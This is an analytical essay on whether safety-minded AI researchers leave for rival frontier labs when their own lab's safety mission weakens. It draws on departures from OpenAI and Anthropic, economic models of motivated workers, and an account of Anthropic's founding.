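# Do mission-driven AI researchers move to a rival lab when their own lab's safety mission weakens?

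## The choices open to staff and what would count as evidence

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which all say publicly that they want advanced AI to be safe as well as powerful. Some of their researchers are mission-driven, meaning they joined largely because of that purpose. Nobody can observe motives directly, so the evidence for them has to be what researchers said or gave up. These researchers have scarce skills that rival labs want, so those who lose faith in one lab's safety mission can often find much the same work at a competitor.

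A common claim is that when a lab's safety mission appears to weaken, its mission-driven researchers move to a rival lab whose mission looks stronger. Lazzaro (2024) made this claim in *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages*, published in Fortune in May 2024, the week Jan Leike joined Anthropic. Leike had co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team, which was set up to control AI much smarter than people, and his new job looked almost identical to his old one. Lazzaro inferred that a lab's safety record might come to matter in hiring alongside pay, and that resignations from OpenAI showed top researchers would go elsewhere if they thought their company was on a dangerous path. Anthropic had benefited most so far. The evidence was Leike's move, an uncounted series of resignations, and the earlier departure of Anthropic's founders from OpenAI.

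Fletcher and Khan (2026) make the claim with less hedging in *Pathways to AGI*, a Salford Business School study of how today's AI systems came about. They describe a pattern in which OpenAI's most safety-focused researchers move to Anthropic. They also describe a broader pattern in which safety-minded people leave OpenAI for Anthropic or new ventures, while commercially minded people stay or come back.

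Their data is a network graph of about 60 named people, mostly leaders, and about 40 organisations. A link can stand for a job, a research collaboration or an investment. The graph is a reasonable way to see who is connected to whom, but it doesn't show why anyone moved. Their chapter on personnel also gives no criteria for who counts as safety-focused and doesn't report how many safety researchers stayed.

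The individual histories in that chapter fit the broad version better than the narrow one. Leike left OpenAI for Anthropic, but Ilya Sutskever, who led the Superalignment team with him, founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence. Lilian Weng, OpenAI's vice-president for research and safety, joined the founding group of another new company, Thinking Machines Lab. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who did much to develop the training of models on human feedback, went to Anthropic in August 2024 but had left for Thinking Machines by February 2025.

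### The labs and their missions

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a non-profit research lab. In its Charter, the company says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) "benefits all of humanity", and that it will try to build "safe and beneficial AGI" itself. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

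Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic, the maker of Claude, in 2021. It is a public benefit corporation, a company with a public purpose written into its legal documents. Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on* states that purpose as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, and tells staff that the mission has the final say in decisions.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, makes the Gemini models. Its mission is to build AI responsibly to benefit humanity, according to its *Finding humour in AI*. Meta and xAI, the company Elon Musk founded in 2023, also train frontier models and recruit from the same small pool of people.

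The labs' mission statements are so similar that their wording alone would have given a researcher little reason to leave OpenAI for Anthropic. "A stronger mission" therefore has to refer to a lab's conduct: what it has promised, what it funds, and what it does when safety work would delay a product.

### Four things that can look like a weakened mission

The most literal way for a safety mission to weaken is through a change to the mission itself, and OpenAI is a much-discussed example. As a tax-exempt organisation, it had to describe its mission in a yearly filing to the US tax authority. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) puts the texts for 2016 to 2024 in order. In the early texts, OpenAI aimed to help the world build "safe AI technology". In 2021 its stated aim became building that technology itself, and in 2022 it added the word "safely" to its description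 of AI that benefits humanity. The 2024 filing cut the text to one sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, and removed the references to safety and the phrase about being unconstrained by a need for financial return.

Ebrahim, a management professor who noticed that OpenAI had deleted "safely" from its mission statement, connects the deletion in *Does AI serve society or shareholders* to OpenAI's change from a non-profit into a business increasingly focused on profit. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, reports that Ebrahim also worries it will be hard to hold boards accountable for a goal their mission doesn't mention. OpenAI responded that it had changed the words to serve the same goal. Gioino also writes that "safely" had been in every previous filing, but the texts printed in the same article show that the word first appears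 in the 2022 version.

The surviving sentence is also close to the one in OpenAI's 2018 Charter, and OpenAI (2026) used it again in a policy agenda that lists safety among its priorities. So the deletion is weak evidence that OpenAI's aims changed in 2024. It's better evidence that OpenAI became less accountable, because, as Willison points out, the tax authority can use the statement to judge whether a non-profit is sticking to its purpose.

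Anthropic's legal purpose barely changed between 2021 and 2024. Willison (2026) found that it was reworded once after the 2021 version, which referred to humanity's "cultural, social and technological improvement", and then stayed the same in every document up to 2024. Evidence that Anthropic drifted in those years would have to come from something other than its stated purpose.

One place to look for a weakening mission is a lab's safety commitments, the specific public promises that outsiders can check. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties a model's capabilities to the safeguards it requires, consists largely of such promises. A lab can drop a commitment without changing its mission statement, or break one without changing any text. For example, Lazzaro, citing a colleague's reporting, writes that OpenAI never gave the Superalignment team the resources it had promised.

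A lab can also close a team. OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team less than a year after announcing it. Closures are attractive as evidence because they are easy to date, but the work may continue under another manager, and a lab can reorganise for reasons unrelated to safety.

Staff may also have the impression that their lab is drifting from its mission. When Leike resigned, he said that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". He was well placed to know and may well have been right, but this is a judgement about priorities, and two colleagues in the same meetings could disagree about it in good faith.

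At OpenAI in May 2024, a reportedly unmet promise, the closure of a team and an impression that the lab was drifting from its mission coincided, so it's difficult to say which of them led anyone to leave. The shortened mission statement in OpenAI's tax filing is an unlikely cause, because OpenAI released that filing in November 2025, a year and a half after Leike left.

### What a disappointed researcher can do

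There are five broad options:

1. Stay and say nothing.
2. Stay and object from inside, which scholars of organisations call voice, as against exit.
3. Join a rival lab.
4. Found a company, as Sutskever did.
5. Go to an outside organisation (a non-profit, evaluator, university or government body that doesn't train frontier models for sale) or leave the field.

The claim that researchers join a rival can only be judged against the other four choices. Joe Benton left Anthropic for METR, an outside organisation that independently evaluates how safe AI companies' systems are. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026), he explains his decision by arguing that competition pushes every frontier company to underinvest in safety. A researcher who believes this would not expect to escape the problem by moving to another frontier company. Lazzaro suggested government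 as a further destination for people disillusioned with the industry, though it can't match private salaries.

People can also take several of these options in turn. Jacob Coxon left OpenAI for Anthropic looking for more caution, according to The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026), and quit the industry that September, saying neither company was acting responsibly. His move to Anthropic, counted alone, supports the claim, but his later exit is an example of a rival failing to keep a mission-driven researcher for even a year.

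Some safety-minded people join a lab without having left a competitor that disappointed them. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) describes moving from a philanthropic funder to Anthropic to help design Claude's character. A count of safety researchers joining Anthropic would include him, though he did not leave a rival lab.

The people who stay matter most when calculating what share of researchers move to a rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 mission-driven researchers lose confidence in their lab, and 70 stay, 15 join a rival and 15 go elsewhere. Half of those who left joined a rival, so someone studying only departures might reasonably see a pattern, but just 15% of the full group did, and most stayed. Journalists and researchers studying the question mostly see the 30 who left, because a departure is easier to notice than a decision to stay.

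### Four tests for a reported case

Evidence about why a researcher reportedly moved includes what they said, whether the timing fits a change in the lab's safety mission, where they went, and whether comparable colleagues without safety motives moved the same way. Each of these can be misleading on its own, partly because of the contracts that lab employees sign.

People's own statements about why they left are the most direct evidence of motive, and Leike's was unusually blunt. But people who leave on principle have more reason to write a public letter than people who leave for higher pay, so a collection of resignation letters will overrepresent principled departures. People also have several motives at once and tend to publish the one that reflects best on them.

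Silence is also hard to interpret, because a departing employee may have signed a non-disparagement agreement. This is a promise not to criticise an employer in public, and it can still apply after the employee leaves. Lazzaro counts the "intense" agreements that OpenAI had made employees sign as one of the company's 2024 scandals. Someone who signed one and left without comment may have been happy, or as worried as Leike.

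Staff who mention a lab's "mission" when they leave may not mean its safety mission. Cat Wu, who ran product for Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, left on 30 October 2026 and announced within days that she would lead product management for OpenAI's core products. Infobae's *Cat Wu, jefa de producto de Claude Code, dejó Anthropic* (2026) reports that her goodbye message gave no reason for leaving. She did say that she respected OpenAI partly because it treats good products as part of its mission, which has little to do with the safety mission.

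Timing is the next thing to check. If a researcher resigns the week a lab breaks a promise, the broken promise is an obvious possible cause, but if the resignation came first, that cause is mostly ruled out. This check requires accurate dates, which aren't always available. Fletcher and Khan put Sutskever's departure in June 2024, although their own reference list includes a Bloomberg report from May about the closure of his team after he had left.

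Pay can also affect when researchers leave. Labs pay partly in shares that employees come to own over time, on a vesting schedule. A disillusioned researcher might wait months for a vesting date, and a contented one might leave just after it. Departures also cluster for reasons outsiders can't see. Wu was the third prominent member of the Claude Code group to leave in about ten days, while Anthropic was reportedly heading for a stock-market listing at the end of November. If a safety researcher had left in the same two weeks, an observer could have found some nearby event to explain the departure.

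Where someone goes is better evidence of their motives when going there means giving something up. Pay is an unlikely reason to give up a lab salary for a government job, for example. But a researcher might join a fast-growing rival because of pay, growth, interest in the work or safety, and the choice of destination doesn't show which. Lazzaro cites reports that packages for experienced researchers and engineers were already as high as $10 million in 2024.

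Employment law also affects where staff go. A non-compete clause bars an employee from working for a competitor for a set period after leaving. California, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, voids almost all such clauses, so staff can move between the two within days, as Wu did. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and English courts will enforce a non-compete they consider reasonable. A researcher there who goes to a university before joining a rival lab might be acting on conviction or waiting for a non-compete to expire.

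The comparison with colleagues is the most useful of the four and the one that reports of departures most often omit. If engineers and product managers with no particular interest in safety moved from OpenAI to Anthropic at the same rate as safety researchers, the safety mission would explain little, even if the letters were sincere. Fletcher and Khan's broad version amounts to this comparison, since they say commercially minded people stay at OpenAI or return to it. They name several who returned. Kyle Kosic, an engineer, came back from xAI in May 2024, the month Leike left, and three researchers came back together from Thinking Machines in January 2026.

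Without a rule for classifying people as mission-driven or commercially minded, an analyst might call someone commercially minded because they went back to OpenAI, then cite the return as proof that commercially minded people go back. Fletcher and Khan themselves list better counteroffers and OpenAI's superior resources as possible explanations for the three moves from Thinking Machines. Wu's move from Anthropic to OpenAI fits their account, but it is a single case, and she is a product manager rather than a researcher.

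Larger samples help only if they separate safety researchers from other staff. Even then, the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to motive. For example, a lab that is expanding its safety research will hire safety researchers from all its competitors, including those whose safety missions seem intact. The strongest evidence would be that safety researchers and their colleagues left a lab at about the same rate until it weakened a safety commitment, after which the safety researchers left faster and went mainly to a rival with a better record. If they went mainly to evaluators and universities, or if most of them stayed and argued, concern about safety would still be affecting what they did, but the claim that they move to rivals would be wrong.

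## Why a researcher might follow a mission to a rival

The economist Albert Hirschman introduced the terms exit and voice, for leaving a declining organisation and complaining to it, in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). The book is theoretical and reasons from cases instead of testing a dataset. One case was the Nigerian railway, which performed badly even though its customers could send their goods by truck. Hirschman thought competition from trucks had weakened the pressure on the railway to improve. The customers who minded bad service most were the first to switch, so the railway lost its most persistent critics, and public money could make up for the lost fees.

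A frontier lab could lose its critics in the same way. Researchers who can get a similar job at a competitor within days have less reason to spend months arguing with their managers. But Hirschman also thought that being able to leave gives a complaint its force, because managers listen to people they might lose. In his account, loyalty keeps people around long enough to complain. So easy movement between labs could make objections rarer or more effective, and the theory doesn't settle which.

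Hirschman also discussed organisations whose products people can't escape by leaving. For example, an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country that is fighting it. He observed that members of such an organisation may find it harder to leave as it gets worse, because they feel they have to stay and prevent something terrible. Researchers who think their lab might cause a catastrophe are in a similar position, since they would face it wherever they worked. Some of the most worried researchers might therefore be among the last to leave.

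### Giving up pay for a purpose

Hirschman wrote mainly about customers and members, who don't draw a salary. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) models paid workers who also care about their employer's mission. In the simplest version, a worker chooses a level of effort *e*, which equals the probability that a project succeeds. This effort lowers the worker's payoff by *e*²/2. If the project succeeds, the worker gets a bonus *b* plus satisfaction θ, which is larger when worker and employer share a mission. The worker's best choice is *e* = *b* + θ.

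The employer gains π from a success and keeps π − *b* after paying the bonus. Its best choice is the bonus that maximises (π − *b*)(*b* + θ), which is *b* = (π − θ)/2 as long as π is larger than θ. Suppose, with invented numbers, that π is 0.8. A worker who doesn't care about the mission gets a bonus of 0.4 and succeeds 40% of the time. A worker with θ = 0.4 gets a bonus of only 0.2 and succeeds 60% of the time. (This leaves out competing job offers, which can force the employer to pay more.)

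In Besley and Ghatak's model, an employer gets more work for a smaller bonus from people who share its mission. If a lab's mission weakens, the staff who believed in it become less motivated by it. The lab then has to pay them more for less effort, and a competitor whose mission still suits them can hire them more cheaply. This is a respectable formal argument that mission-driven researchers move to rivals, but the model assumes this motivation exists and can't be used to measure it in anyone. Besley and Ghatak also warn that a good match between staff and mission can entrench resistance to change, because staff have reasons to defend a mission they share. The model therefore gives some support to the idea that they would stay and oppose the change.

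*Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (Stern, 1999), a working paper published in a journal in 2004, found evidence among biologists that scientists accept less money for work they value. Stern used 166 research job offers to 66 biologists with PhDs, each of whom had at least two offers. The average salary offered was a little over $60,000. Comparing offers to the same person, he estimated that employers who allowed their scientists to publish paid about 25% less than those who didn't. His baseline estimate was 27%, and about 20% was typical across his various measures of scientific freedom.

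Stern found a discount for permission to publish only when he compared offers made to the same scientist. When he ignored who had received each offer, the discount disappeared, probably because the most able scientists were offered both more freedom and more money. Comparing average pay at two AI labs has the same problem. If Anthropic's staff earn as much as OpenAI's, they could still be giving up pay, since each of them might have had a higher offer elsewhere.

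The 25% figure is less reliable than it looks, though. More than nine in ten offers allowed publishing, and Stern had the relevant salary data for only 123 offers, so the estimate probably depends on a dozen or fewer offers that prohibited it. The discount was also smaller, and only marginally significant, when he excluded academic jobs. Permission to publish also differs from a safety mission, because it helps a scientist's own reputation, whereas a safety mission is mostly supposed to benefit other people.

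Individual scientists also differ a lot from the average. Sauermann and Roach, in *The Price of Silence*, asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary they would accept in industrial research jobs that differed only in their opportunities to publish. The premium they wanted for giving up publishing varied widely. Many cared little about publishing, and some seemed to consider it a burden. More able scientists tended to want a larger premium. The title of Sauermann and Roach's study of more than 1,900 PhD candidates, *Not all scientists pay to be scientists* (2014), is a reminder that people in the same profession can have different values.

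Sauermann and Roach add that a scientist who accepts lower pay because publications will help their career may want higher pay later, or leave to get it elsewhere. Someone might likewise join an AI lab with a reputation for safety because it looks good on a CV. That person and a true believer would both have taken a pay cut to join, so the pay cut alone doesn't show that a researcher is mission-driven.

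### Broken promises and where people go

Pay studies describe how people choose a job, but the claim about rivals concerns what people do when a job they already have changes. Management scholars use the term "psychological contract" for an employee's beliefs about what they and their employer owe each other. In *Violations of principle* (2003), Thompson and Bunderson proposed that these obligations can include support for a cause, which they called "ideological currency", as well as things such as pay and job security. Their conceptual paper describes when employees are likely to feel that their employer has broken an ideological promise, but it doesn't measure how many of them leave.

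The idea explains why a lab can treat its researchers very well and still lose their trust. Unlike a pay cut, which wrongs the employee, abandoning a safety commitment mainly wrongs the people it was meant to protect, so offering the employee more money doesn't repair the damage. Bunderson, in *How work ideologies shape the psychological contracts of professional employees*, applied related reasoning to doctors and suggested that their response to a broken obligation depends on whether it was professional or administrative. Similarly, a safety researcher might tolerate years of poor administration but resign over one model release that breaks a safety commitment.

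In *When does corporate social responsibility reduce employee turnover?* (2017), Carnahan, Kryscynski and Olson studied departures among lawyers at large firms before and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. They expected a firm's social responsibility work to retain people who wanted more meaning from their jobs. The attacks were useful to the study because they made some lawyers question their choice of career. According to the Public Affairs Council's *Corporate Responsibility Benefits Continue to Build*, the researchers expected this shock to be greater for lawyers born in New York City.

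Law firms that did more social responsibility work lost moderately fewer lawyers to start-up law firms and to other occupations. Carnahan and colleagues considered these the moves most likely to reflect a wish for meaningful work. If a sense of purpose keeps people from founding a firm or changing occupation, losing it should make those moves more likely. An AI researcher would then be at least as likely to leave for a start-up or an outside organisation as for a rival lab. The comparison is loose because a law firm's charitable work is separate from its main business, while a lab's safety mission concerns the product itself.

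*Corporate Social Initiatives and Employee Retention* (2015) also links purpose with staying. Among about 10,000 employees of a global consulting firm, it found better retention in those who took part in a social initiative. But employees who volunteered may have already liked the firm more, so this is weaker evidence about what would happen if the firm abandoned its initiatives.

### What a rival lab offers

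A researcher who wants to study the most capable AI models has few possible employers, because those models are private property and training them takes enormous computing power. A university group can study openly released models or query a commercial one from outside, but it usually can't see how a frontier model was trained or change its training. Researchers who move to a rival keep most of that access, but would lose some of it at a non-profit. This is probably the best practical reason to prefer a rival to an outside organisation.

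Carlsmith made a version of this argument in his November 2025 essay announcing his move to Anthropic. He listed things that frontier companies are unusually well placed to do, including public demonstrations of worrying model behaviour and research on their own models into alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend). He had spent years writing about AI development from a distance and wanted to see it up close. He also wanted to work with the people most likely to put good alignment methods into practice.

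A rival may also have a team that will continue the same research. Leike could keep working on much the same problem after he left OpenAI, and someone in his position loses little work by moving. Carlsmith likewise thought that Anthropic was a notably better place than anywhere else for his work on Claude's character. A researcher whose speciality the rival doesn't work on would have to start again, and might well stay despite having the same doubts about their employer.

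Former colleagues at the rival lab also make a move easier. They can tell a worried friend what the lab is really like, which the friend can't learn from its public statements, and they make it a more pleasant place to work. Carlsmith counted having many colleagues with a similar focus as a benefit of working at Anthropic. But friendships also make it harder to tell how many researchers move for the mission. If one researcher changes labs over safety and four friends follow because they like working together, an observer would see five safety researchers make the same move in the same month, even though only one moved for the mission.

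Some researchers also want influence over whichever lab is most likely to build the most powerful systems, which they could reasonably want if they expect a few companies to make the decisions that matter. This is often given as a reason for joining Anthropic, but it applies to the leading lab, so it can equally be a reason to stay at a lab they no longer trust. Carlsmith knew safety-focused people at institutions he considered much more likely than Anthropic to be doing net harm, and he still thought they were right to work there.

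Finally, a researcher might leave to stop helping the old lab. Moving to a rival takes skill from the old lab and gives it to a competitor, so it changes the labs' relative positions more than moving to a university would. The size of the effect depends on how easily the old lab can replace the researcher. This reason is strongest for engineers who make models more capable, and weaker for safety researchers, because they would be withdrawing work they wanted the lab to do more of, and their replacements may care less about it.

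### Reasons to stay, or to avoid every lab

A researcher who leaves also gives up influence at the lab that seems to need it most. They may have taken years to earn their managers' trust, and they would have to earn it again at a rival. If the rival already has many safety researchers, one more may add little there, while the old lab is much worse off without them. Carlsmith took seriously the problem of safety researchers concentrating at Anthropic, which could produce groupthink, make people reluctant to criticise the company, and leave too few safety researchers elsewhere. He said he was mostly "biting the bullet" on adding to the concentration.

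Other objections apply to every frontier lab. A safety-minded company still competes with the others, which may make all of them move faster. Carlsmith granted that someone who joins an institution should expect, to a first approximation, to strengthen whatever it is already doing, so joining is harmful if that work is harmful. He guessed that Anthropic does more good than harm, because he felt worse when he imagined the industry without it. But he was less sure of this than he'd have liked, and he noted that the comparison has to include what Anthropic's staff would be doing instead.

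Carlsmith also argued that this needn't decide the matter, because one person's work can be good even if their employer's overall effect is bad. That seems right, but a safety researcher at almost any lab could say the same, so the argument supports staying at the old lab as much as moving to a new one. He also said he was more comfortable joining Anthropic than some of its competitors because he thought better of its attitude to safety. A researcher who follows a mission to a rival would need that kind of preference, although Carlsmith wasn't leaving a competing lab himself.

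People who think the priority is to slow or halt frontier development, which Carlsmith calls "capability restraint", have a further reason to stay outside the labs, because companies have strong incentives to resist being restrained. Carlsmith acknowledged this worry, but answered that the world also needs technical progress on safety, and that insiders can help with restraint by sharing credible evidence of danger or supporting regulation. Yet he was wary of any plan that relies on Anthropic doing such things at crippling cost to its business. This is a big concession, because inside influence would be most valuable in a crisis where safety and revenue conflict.

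Carlsmith joined Anthropic even though he put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thought no company, Anthropic included, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He also thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race by itself, and wished he were more confident that it would. So joining a lab doesn't show that a researcher trusts it very much, because they may just think it's the most useful place available.

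Working inside a lab can also change what people say and think. Carlsmith negotiated terms that required Anthropic's approval for public writing about his work there but let him write freely on other topics if he made clear that he spoke for himself. He worried about informal pressure too, and about absorbing the views of the people around him. A researcher who moves to another lab still faces these problems, though they may find their new colleagues more agreeable.

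Money can also affect a person's judgement without their noticing. A reader of the essay asked why someone with influence over Claude's design should own shares that might lose value if he concluded a model was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He planned to accept the shares for now and keep thinking about it. The sum was large enough that he wouldn't turn it down casually. He could donate it, and he also had ordinary reasons to want it, like security, family and the freedom to fund his own projects.

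An Anthropic employee replied in the same discussion that the value of their shares had almost no effect on their decisions, and that friends, status and a stable job were much larger sources of bias. Another commenter fairly objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The point about friends and status is still a good one, because it applies even to people who own no shares. It's also a reason to expect staff to underestimate how much their own lab has drifted.

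Donations make it even harder to separate money from mission. According to a commenter who described helping colleagues plan their giving, Anthropic would add $3 for every $1 that relatively early employees donated from up to half of their equity, and $1 for every $1 that later employees donated from up to a quarter of theirs. For someone who intends to give the money away, more equity partly means more money for causes they believe in. They could move to a rival for a larger share package, or stay at their current lab to keep one, and sincerely describe either decision as altruistic.

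Carlsmith, who had thought hard about the ethics of working at a company that builds advanced AI, said he hoped he would admit his mistake and leave Anthropic if he came to think that joining had been wrong. But he thought that if he left, the most likely reason would be better work somewhere else, rather than ethical concerns. He made this prediction before he started the job, and he may be unusual.

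### A worked example

In this example, which uses invented numbers, a researcher scores each job by adding its pay to the value they place on its mission, then subtracting a penalty for switching. Their current lab scores 100 for pay and 40 for mission, for a total of 140. A rival lab scores 95 for pay and 45 for mission, less a switching penalty of 15, for a total of 125. An outside organisation scores 40 for pay and 60 for mission, less a switching penalty of 5, for a total of 95.

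The researcher stays, even though they like the rival's mission slightly better. The table gives the totals after different changes in the labs' missions.

| What happens | Stay | Rival lab | Outside organisation | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 140 | 125 | 95 | Stay |
| Home lab's mission falls by 25 | 115 | 125 | 95 | Rival lab |
| Both labs' missions fall by 25 | 115 | 100 | 95 | Stay |
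| Both labs' missions fall by 50 | 90 | 75 | 95 | Outside organisation |

The home lab's mission falls by the same 25 points in the second and third rows, but the researcher moves to the rival only if the rival's mission holds up. With these numbers, moving there is better than staying only if the home lab declines by more than 15 points relative to the rival, which doesn't happen when both labs decline together. In that case, the researcher stays through a moderate decline, because the pay is good and the alternatives are no better, and goes to the outside organisation once the decline exceeds 45 points.

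After a fall of 50, the home lab's mission is worth −10 to the researcher, meaning they now think working there does harm, and the salary has to make up for it. Someone could reach that view even if their own duties hadn't changed because, as Carlsmith points out, working at an institution can strengthen its existing direction.

If only one lab's safety mission weakens, its mission-driven researchers should move to rivals, but if safety missions weaken across the industry, most should stay where they are or leave frontier labs altogether. The dates and destinations of researchers' moves can be used to test this prediction. Benton's move from Anthropic to an evaluator fits what we would expect from an industry-wide decline.

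Colleagues who don't care about the mission are a useful comparison because none of the changes in the table would make them leave. With the same pay and switching costs but a mission value of zero everywhere, their score is 100 for staying, 80 for the rival and 35 for the outside organisation.

Money can produce the same move. If the rival raises its pay by 16 points and neither mission changes, its total rises to 141 and the researcher leaves. Money can also hide a researcher's loss of faith in the mission. Suppose the home lab's mission has fallen by 25 points, but the researcher would forfeit shares worth 12 points by leaving before a vesting date. The rival's total drops to 113, just below the 115 for staying, so the researcher waits, and an outsider might mistake this for loyalty.

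The table also leaves out Hirschman's other option, which is to stay and object. Suppose the researcher thinks objecting might persuade the home lab to restore the 25 points it lost. If objecting has no downside, staying to argue is better than moving to the rival whenever the chance of success is above 40%. A researcher with real influence could therefore stay after a broken promise that leads a junior colleague to leave. In practice objecting does have downsides, and people who have just lost an argument may underestimate their chance of winning the next one.

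The example also assumes that the researcher knows how much each lab's mission has weakened. Researchers attend their own lab's meetings but know the rival mostly through its announcements. An industry-wide decline can therefore look like a problem with one company, and a researcher may move to a rival and only then discover that it is no better. Coxon's move from OpenAI to Anthropic and then out of the industry is consistent with this.

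## 2020 to 2023: Anthropic's founding and OpenAI's board crisis

The earliest evidence that mission-driven researchers move to rival labs is the group that left OpenAI to found Anthropic. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI (2020) announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving after nearly five years to start a new project with "a handful" of colleagues. AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) lists eleven former OpenAI staff at Anthropic by June 2021, most of whom had left in December or January. The list omits Chris Olah, who announced his departure at about the same time and co-founded Anthropic.

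The eleven included people who had made OpenAI's models more capable, as well as people whose jobs had been about safety. Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister, had been vice-president of safety and policy, and Jack Clark had been policy director. Tom Brown had been the lead engineer on GPT-3, then OpenAI's most powerful language model, and Sam McCandlish had been a research lead.

### What had changed at OpenAI

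In 2019 OpenAI set up a "capped-profit" arm, a business that could pay investors returns up to a fixed limit, and took $1 billion from Microsoft. In 2020 it released its first commercial product, which sold access to its models. OpenAI also licensed its technology exclusively to Microsoft, according to AI Business.

The Microsoft deal directly affected a safety commitment in OpenAI's Charter. OpenAI had promised to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project came close to building AGI safely first. Tech Brew, citing Amodei's notes, reports that preserving this "merge and assist" clause was his top safety demand during the negotiations. In June 2019, as the deal was closing, he discovered a provision that let Microsoft block any merger.

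According to an account quoted in *OpenAI #16*, by the blogger Zvi, Amodei then thought that 80% of the Charter had just been betrayed, as he later recalled. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, denied that the provision existed until Amodei read it aloud to him. This is mostly Amodei's version, and Altman says he doesn't remember the exchange. If it's accurate, OpenAI had badly weakened a safety commitment while leaving the Charter's text unchanged.

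### Conflicting accounts of the split

Early press coverage attributed the split between Anthropic's founders and OpenAI to OpenAI's growing commercial focus. Waters and Kruppa (2021), in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*, cited two people familiar with the split, who traced it to disagreements about OpenAI's direction after Microsoft's investment. Matuschak quotes the passage in *Anthropic AI*.

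OpenAI's announcement was friendly but partly consistent with this, since the company expected the new project to focus less on product development and more on research. Amodei told colleagues that he and OpenAI still shared the goal of safe AGI. Both sides hoped to collaborate, so neither had much reason to make a dispute public.

In a November 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Dario Amodei*), Amodei denied that the group left because of the Microsoft deal or because they disliked commercialisation. He had helped to commercialise GPT-3 himself. He wanted a cautious and honest organisation where safety was more than something to mention when recruiting. He had decided that arguing with someone else's vision was unproductive, and that it was better to leave with people he trusted and pursue his own.

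Dario Amodei's explanation for leaving OpenAI has become harsher over the years. His account in Fortune's *Anthropic's CEO says why he quit his job at OpenAI* (2023) was mild. Some colleagues believed that models would keep improving with more computing power and that this had to come with work on safety, and they wanted to work together. By 2025 he was saying that he had lost trust in the sincerity of OpenAI's leaders, according to The Decoder. NDTV reports him saying that he hadn't been convinced OpenAI was serious about building AI the right way. In June 2026 he told Bloomberg that there was no point arguing with people whose vision you don't share and whom you don't trust, according to Business Today (2026).

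These versions don't contradict each other, and people who leave a company on good terms are usually polite about it. But the harsher versions date from when Anthropic and OpenAI were fierce competitors and Anthropic had a lot to gain from looking more trustworthy. In a March 2026 account in To Vima, Keach Hagey and Berber Jin write that people inside Anthropic describe its brand strategy as presenting the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals.

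Amodei's denial is hard to reconcile with some of what he wrote before he left. His notes record his anger about Microsoft's veto. Hagey and Jin also describe a long memo from his final weeks at OpenAI, in which he divided AI companies into "market" companies, which try to improve the world by selling products, and "public good" companies, which do safety research and prepare for the dangers of AGI. He classed OpenAI as a market company and thought the ideal mix was 75% public good and 25% market.

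OpenAI's commercial direction clearly mattered to him, but he didn't object to selling products as such. His ideal company would have done some business, and Anthropic was for-profit from the start. The timing also suggests that the Microsoft deal wasn't the immediate cause of his departure, because he stayed for about 18 months after discovering the veto and asked for a promotion during that time. The deal could still have damaged his trust in Altman, and he now gives a loss of trust as his reason for leaving.

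### Power and personal conflict

Hagey and Jin report a struggle over power and credit that began before the Microsoft deal. In 2018 Amodei agreed to stay at OpenAI on the condition that Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, two of its co-founders, wouldn't be in charge. He then learned that Altman had told them they could fire Altman if he did a bad job. Amodei later fought to keep Brockman off the language-model project, and he complained that Altman underplayed his contributions. At a meeting in early 2020, Altman accused the Amodeis of encouraging colleagues to send the board negative feedback about him. They denied it, and the meeting ended in shouting.

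In late 2020, Altman tried to persuade Amodei to stay. Amodei said he would stay only if he reported directly to the board, and that he couldn't work with Brockman. Neither condition was about Microsoft, products or a particular safety commitment. He may have wanted direct access to the board to protect safety work, or set terms he expected Altman to refuse. Still, the conditions suggest that he cared at least as much about who ran OpenAI as about what it had promised.

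The personal and safety motives for the split may have overlapped. A researcher who thinks the chief executive is dishonest has little reason to believe any safety commitment he makes, so a personal falling-out can also be a loss of faith in the mission. Amodei had also considered quitting over a matter of principle in 2017, when Brockman floated the idea of selling AGI to the nuclear powers on the UN Security Council, including Russia and China. This evidence does not support attributing the split purely to safety or purely to status.

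Founding a company also isn't much of a financial sacrifice. Anthropic raised $124 million within four months of registering in California, and its founders owned shares. By March 2026, investors valued it at more than $300 billion. Nobody could have counted on that in 2020, but the founders' decision to start a company doesn't rule out ambition as a motive.

The Amodeis have given most of the public explanations for the departures, so much less is public about why the others left. Many of the group had worked together on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and Amodei's circle at OpenAI was close enough to have a nickname, "the pandas". Some members may have left mainly to stay with their colleagues.

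The founders started a new lab instead of joining one of several existing rivals, such as Google, which owned DeepMind and where Amodei had worked before OpenAI. He said he wanted to combine large-scale training with safety work, under people he trusted, and apparently no existing lab offered him that. The founding is therefore weak evidence that researchers go to competitors, which is how Lazzaro uses it, though it did create a competitor that later researchers could join.

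### Paul Christiano's departure

Paul Christiano is a clear example of a mission-driven researcher. He had led alignment research at OpenAI since 2017 and was a main architect of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers. He left in early 2021 for a new non-profit, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), rather than a rival lab. *Announcing the alignment research center* (Christiano, 2021) introduced ARC that April.

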